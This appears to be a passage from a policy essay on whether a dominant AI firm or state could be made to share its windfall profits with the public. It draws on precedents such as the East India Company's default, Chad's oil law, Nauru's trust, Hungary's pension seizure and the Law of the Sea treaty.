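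Company officials in Bengal also kept issuing bills that the London office had to pay. *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) reports that their value rose from about £297,000 in 1770–71 to £1.58 million the following year. The Company ran out of money in 1772. The next year, the government lent it £1.4 million and suspended the £400,000 payments.

A windfall clause would avoid part of this problem, because a firm with no profit owes nothing. But the amount due would still depend on the firm's accounts, and an AI firm with thousands of subsidiaries might be as hard to audit as the Company was. The rescue also gave Parliament a chance to regulate the Company, which it did through the laws described in UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. A dominant AI firm might never need a loan, so a government could not count on having the same chance.

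The Mughal emperor did much worse than Britain. The Company had promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return for the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It stopped paying in the early 1770s, after he moved to Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, a rival power. The Company had kept its promise to Britain for as long as it could afford to, but it could break its promise to the emperor because it already controlled Bengal and he had no way to take it back or otherwise threaten the Company.

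### How Libya got better terms from oil companies

Governments have sometimes forced powerful companies to pay more than they had agreed to. In 1970 Libya's new military government wanted more money for its oil and began with Occidental Petroleum, which was much smaller than the major oil companies and got almost all of its non-US oil from Libya. The government ordered production cuts until Occidental had lost almost half of its Libyan output. Occidental asked Exxon for cheap replacement oil, but they did not reach a deal. In September Occidental accepted a higher tax rate and a 30-cent increase in the official per-barrel price used to calculate its tax. The major companies accepted similar terms within weeks.

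Iran had gone further in 1951 by nationalising the British company that produced its oil. The major companies refused to buy Iranian oil and produced more in other countries. Iran's exports almost stopped, and in 1953 the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow its prime minister.

The outcome depended largely on whether the company could manage without the country. Occidental could not manage without Libya, whereas the majors could manage without Iran in 1951. An AI company with data centres in twenty countries would be in a strong position if one of them demanded more money, but in a weaker one if all twenty acted together. Libya also gained from competition among the oil companies, because it could start with the one that had the fewest alternatives. Governments would lose that advantage if a single AI firm were dominant.

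### Why early transfer is stronger, and what it costs

A firm that hands over shares while it is weak gives up the chance to reconsider once it is strong. Under a windfall clause, the firm decides each year whether to pay, and the payments come due when refusing is most profitable.

This advantage can make a small early gift of shares worth as much as a much larger promise. Suppose the public has a 10% chance of collecting a windfall payment from a dominant firm, but an 80% chance of keeping the value of shares it already owns. The public would then do about as well with 1.5% of the shares now as with a promise of 12.4% of the profit later. The probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning could justify accepting a smaller share now whenever the public doubts that the firm would pay later.

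Giving away shares costs a firm something even if no windfall ever comes. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a firm with a 1% chance of earning the 2060 windfall could promise $488 billion a year at a present cost of $649 million. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 12.4% of the shares would cost about $105 billion today, roughly 160 times as much. Even 1.5% would cost $13 billion. A firm would therefore agree to a windfall clause much more readily than to an equally large gift of stock.

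O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a fund holding AI shares for the public has an advantage over their clause, because companies would get used to the fund from the start, whereas a firm approaching a windfall might fight the clause harder. But a fund that tried to buy large stakes would meet resistance too. Many companies have a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new stock cheaply if one investor acquires more than a set portion, often as little as 10–15%. Competition regulators might also object to one fund managing large stakes in several rival AI companies.

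The public would also have to decide how long to keep the shares. Selling them early would put the money out of the firm's reach, but the public would miss the windfall. A fund could sell some of its shares each year, which would protect part of the money but give up some of the later gain.

Early transfers also cover only the companies that exist at the time. Nobody knows which company will become dominant, so the public would need shares in every serious contender, and most of those shares might turn out to be worth little. A start-up founded later could overtake all of them without having given the public any shares. A law could require each new company to hand over shares once it reached a certain size, but a company whose AI improved very quickly might pass that size and become dominant before the government had collected any.

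## Which arrangements would hold against a dominant state?

A dominant state's own citizens have a reasonable chance of being paid as long as the government needs their votes, obeys its courts and cannot easily rewrite the constitution. People abroad have a weaker claim, which depends mostly on what the state still needs from their countries.

### What protects a fund from its own government

Constitutional entrenchment stops an ordinary majority from changing a rule. Alaska's constitution protects the oil money paid into the state's fund, but not the dividend. Entrenchment works only if courts strike down laws that break the rule and the government obeys their rulings.

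Independent managers can stop ministers from directing a fund's money to favoured projects, but the legislature can change the rules those managers work under, as it can in Norway.

A fund that pays many people has many defenders. If Congress cancelled a yearly payment of $1,000, nearly every American would notice. Congress could save money less noticeably by leaving the payment at $1,000 while prices rose. At 3% inflation, the payment would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years.

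### How Chad rewrote its oil law

In 1999 Chad, then one of the world's poorest countries, passed a law on how it would spend future oil money. The law was crucial to the World Bank's support for a pipeline to the coast, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It reserved 10% of royalties and dividends for a Future Generations Fund and most of the rest for areas such as health, education and transport. The oil companies paid the money into an escrow account in London, and it was released only on agreed terms. A committee that included civil society representatives reviewed the spending.

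Oil money began to arrive in late 2003, earlier than expected, and prices rose. Chad's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2008, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). On December 29, 2005, Chad changed the law without the Bank's agreement. It abolished the Future Generations Fund, used its $36 million to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priorities. A week later the Bank froze withdrawals from the London account and suspended about $124 million in aid.

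The account should have been the strongest safeguard, because Chad could not reach money held in London. But the oil companies stopped paying into it for a time at the government's request. The evaluators mention unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise the companies.

In July 2006 Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority areas, which no longer included security. It spent about 58% on them in 2007, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In September 2008, at the World Bank's request, Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed, and the Bank withdrew from the country's oil sector.

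That debt was about 3% of Chad's revenue for the year. The Bank had influence over Chad's government when it was living on $112 million a year, but very little once it had $2 billion. The government blames the failure of the safeguards on its security problems, and rebels did attack the capital in 2006 and 2008. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group thinks the priority areas probably received more money than they would have without the Bank. Even so, the safeguards failed when the payer became rich, which is when an AI fund would need them.

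### How Nauru's trust ran out of money

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, saved part of its phosphate income in a trust. At its peak the trust was worth over A$1.7 billion, according to the Australian Army's website The Cove. The Asian Development Bank's *Report and Recommendation of the President to the Board of Directors* (2016) attributes the trust's losses to weak management, secrecy and a lack of professional investment advice. The government also borrowed heavily against the trust's assets.

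Landowners were entitled to income from one of the trust's funds but received none for the years after June 2001. In 2002 the trustees prepared to pay them A$14.2 million, but the cabinet never approved all the asset sales needed to raise it. The landowners sued, and the trust replied that it had no money to pay them and that the government owed it money.

In *Amwano v Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust* (2007), Nauru's chief justice ruled that the landowners should have received statements of account, but thought it futile to order payment before anyone had worked out how much money was available. At the time, receivers held about A$69 million, roughly 4% of the trust's peak value. The landowners had a legal claim and a court willing to hear it, but the government had still been able to use the trust's assets as security for its own debts.

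Nauru designed its next fund, set up in 2015, to prevent this. The fund is an international organisation under Australian law, with its custodian bank in Australia, and it may not borrow against its assets. Donor governments, including Australia's, sit on its committee, according to the Nauru Intergenerational Trust Fund's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025). The committee decides when payments to Nauru can start, probably in the 2030s, so a future cabinet cannot simply spend the money.

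Keeping a fund's money with a large, friendly neighbour is a good safeguard for a small country, but a dominant state would have no stronger neighbour to hold its money.

### How Hungary took over private pensions

Giving citizens assets in their own names, as Trump Accounts do, should protect those citizens better than a government fund would. However, Hungary took such assets without formally confiscating them.

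By 2010 about three million Hungarians, three-quarters of the workforce, had private pension accounts. Viktor Orbán's new government wanted to redirect pension contributions to the treasury to meet its budget targets. In October the Constitutional Court struck down a 98% tax on large public-sector severance payments. The tax raised little, and Political Capital's *Constitutional Court Curtailed* argued that the government was really worried about its pension plan and new business taxes, which were worth 700 billion forints in 2011.

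On November 16, parliament barred the court from annulling budget laws unless they violated basic human rights. The Centre for Eastern Studies' *Hungary* (2010) reports that 261 of the 386 members voted in favour, three more than the two-thirds majority required.

The pension law followed on December 13. Anyone who kept a private account would stop building up a state pension, which was meant to provide three-quarters of their retirement income. Their employer would still have to pay into the state scheme. *Beyond Nationalization* (Szikra and Kiss, 2017) reports that the government relabelled employers' contributions as a tax to avoid a constitutional challenge. Members had about a month to decide, and 97% gave up their accounts.

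The state took 2.95 trillion forints, or about 10% of GDP and nearly a million forints per member. It used about 2 trillion to reduce its debt and put another 459 billion into the budget, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Government spent private pension funds on state debt*. Officials had promised to record each person's contribution in an individual account, but a 2013 law effectively ended that plan.

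In *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a woman who had kept her private account, partly because she still had her savings. The court did not have to decide whether Hungary had wronged the people who gave theirs up.

The private accounts charged high fees, and their average return after inflation was zero between 1998 and 2005. Szikra and Kiss judge the pension reforms slightly positive overall, although they criticise how the government made them. But legal ownership and a constitutional court did not protect the savers from a government with two-thirds of the seats in parliament. There were many savers, but that did not protect them either, perhaps because most would not have drawn on the money for decades. People who receive a payment every year would probably fight harder to keep it.

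An American government would find it harder to remove a constitutional protection, because doing so requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Supporters of an AI dividend would need the same votes to add it to the constitution.

### What an American fund would leave out

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and would receive nothing from an American fund. Most of them live in countries without a leading AI company, so their governments could not copy the idea. The $350 billion a year that Senator Sanders promises would come to about $42 per person if the whole world shared it. Roughly one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If only they shared the money, each would receive about $420 a year, raising their incomes by more than a third.

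Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because people do not choose where they are born. They admit that their argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met. That argument would support large payments to the poorest people, but not necessarily an equal dividend for everyone. They do not offer a detailed plan for delivering the benefits.

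Under the windfall clause, a worldwide distributor could send money across borders. O'Keefe and colleagues define "firm" broadly enough to include a nation, but they designed the clause for private companies. A government that built the most profitable AI itself would need some other arrangement.

The Windfall Trust began as a Future of Life Institute project and was meant to become such a distributor. A Foresight Institute project summary lists possible legal forms for it, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a Singapore company. *The Missing Institution*, by its founding researcher, Yelizarova, argues for a global dividend. The Windfall Trust now describes itself as a nonprofit guiding society through the economic transition to AI, and publishes articles and a newsletter. No AI company is known to have given it shares or a claim on profits.

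Other researchers treat sharing as part of a bargain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that leading countries could offer AI resources and technology to persuade others to join a safety treaty. It cites Claire Dennis and colleagues, who think leading countries might also share to win a larger part of the world market. In one version of the treaty, members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet its standards. Poorer countries would then be selling their cooperation on safety. Such payments are more reliable than charity, but only while the leading country wants that cooperation.

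A country could also share the technology itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept their obstetric forceps secret for generations, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free. An AI model that anyone can download is like the seat belt, because no government could take back all the copies. But people would still need computers and electricity to run it, and the country that released it could keep its next model secret.

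### The record of the seabed treaty

The closest precedent for a global dividend is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and created an authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The treaty took effect in 1994, but thirty years later there was still no commercial mining under it, so there were no royalties to share.

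The treaty also covers oil and minerals on a country's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. The country owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value of that year's production, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year, where it stays. If a site produced oil worth $5 billion a year, the country would owe $50 million in the sixth year and $350 million in the twelfth. The charge would be fairly easy to check because it is on production rather than profit. No country was known to have made such a payment by 2024.

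The United States never joined the treaty. It objected to the rules on seabed mining, and in 1994 other countries agreed to weaken them, partly by dropping a duty to share mining technology. The US Senate still did not approve the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including permits to mine in international waters without the authority's permission. A mining company applied for one within days.

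### What could make a dominant state pay

People owed money by a state usually cannot collect it in court. Under sovereign immunity, a state can be sued in its own courts only if it consents, and foreign courts generally will not judge its acts of government or let creditors seize its public property.

The United States used its immunity from lawsuits this way in the 1930s. It had issued bonds promising repayment in gold dollars of a fixed value, and in 1933 Congress cancelled the promise. A bondholder named John Perry sued for $16,931 on a $10,000 bond. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress had no power to break the promise, but that Perry had not shown any loss and could recover no more than $10,000. Congress then withdrew the government's consent to such lawsuits.

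Foreign creditors have sometimes done better. After Argentina defaulted, hedge funds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship in 2012, but an international tribunal ordered its release. Argentina settled in 2016, after American courts had blocked it from paying its other bondholders. Those courts had power over Argentina because its payments went through New York, and no foreign court has similar power over the United States.

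A treaty would give other countries a clearer claim, but states can leave most treaties. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Its environment minister said staying in would cost about C$14 billion.

Other countries could retaliate with tariffs or bans, which works if those countries are large enough. The World Trade Organization ruled against an American export tax break and allowed the European Union to put tariffs on $4 billion of trade. The tariffs began in March 2004, and Congress voted to repeal the tax break that October. Antigua, a small Caribbean country, also won a case against the United States, over online gambling. In 2007 it gained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but more than a decade later it still had no settlement.

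A dominant state can retaliate too. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A country that tried to tax American AI companies for access to its customers could face the same pressure.

Control of an essential input may be the best remaining means of pressure. In October 2025 China announced broad new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. Within weeks it suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States lowered some tariffs. Taiwan and the Netherlands have similar control over advanced chips, but using it against the United States would be very risky for them. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Dutch have already restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China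 at Washington's urging. A country with very capable AI might also learn to make the inputs itself.

A dominant state, like a dominant firm, would compare the payment with what it would probably lose by refusing. Other countries could increase that loss by jointly controlling access to their markets and supplies, but the state could offer each of them a private deal to leave the group.

### Buying the shares from abroad

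Countries that can buy AI shares themselves, as Norway's fund does, do not have to wait for a treaty. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI.

Poor countries can't afford to do this on a useful scale. A 5% stake in the companies covered by the Sanders bill would give Americans $2,050 per person. To match that, Kenya, with some 57 million people, would need $117 billion, roughly what its economy produces in a year.

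Even rich countries that owned shares in an AI company would depend on its home government to let them collect their money. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia still owned the money but could not use it. Shares in an American company are at least as easy to freeze. A foreign fund could keep them with a bank in another country, but the company would still have to obey an American order not to pay the fund.

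The host state could also take much of the value without singling out any investor. The Sanders levy would halve Norway's stake in every company it covered, and Norwegians would receive none of the payments.

If a government froze shares owned by a friendly country, other foreign investors would worry that theirs were next and might rush to sell. Foreign investors owned about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, and a rush to sell those would hurt American savers and companies. Russia lost access to its reserves only after starting a major war, and many governments acted together. Foreign shareholders are therefore fairly safe while the host country wants their money. If AI made one country so rich that it no longer needed foreign investors, its foreign shareholders would lose most of that protection.

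### Why a strong state might pay anyway

States often keep costly promises that nobody could force them to keep. In 1977 the United States agreed to give Panama control of the Panama Canal at the end of 1999. The Senate approved the main treaty with one more vote than it needed. American troops invaded Panama in 1989 and overthrew its ruler, so the United States could have kept the canal by force. It still handed the canal over on schedule. The canal took in about $5 billion in 2024.

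The Panama Canal treaty was binding in American law, and breaking it would have angered governments across Latin America. The United States also had less to lose by keeping it, since the largest American aircraft carriers no longer fitted through the locks and the country kept the right to defend the canal's neutrality. Even so, Trump said of the canal in his 2025 inaugural address, "we're taking it back". Similar motives could lead a dominant AI power to share some of its wealth, especially if it wanted allies, but the canal case is weaker evidence that it would give up something central to its power.

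The handover also had to happen only once, whereas a yearly payment to foreigners needs the support of every new government. A 2015 British law set a target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would fall to 0.3% by 2027. When ministers miss the target, the law requires only that they explain why to Parliament, and the people who lost the aid could not vote in British elections.
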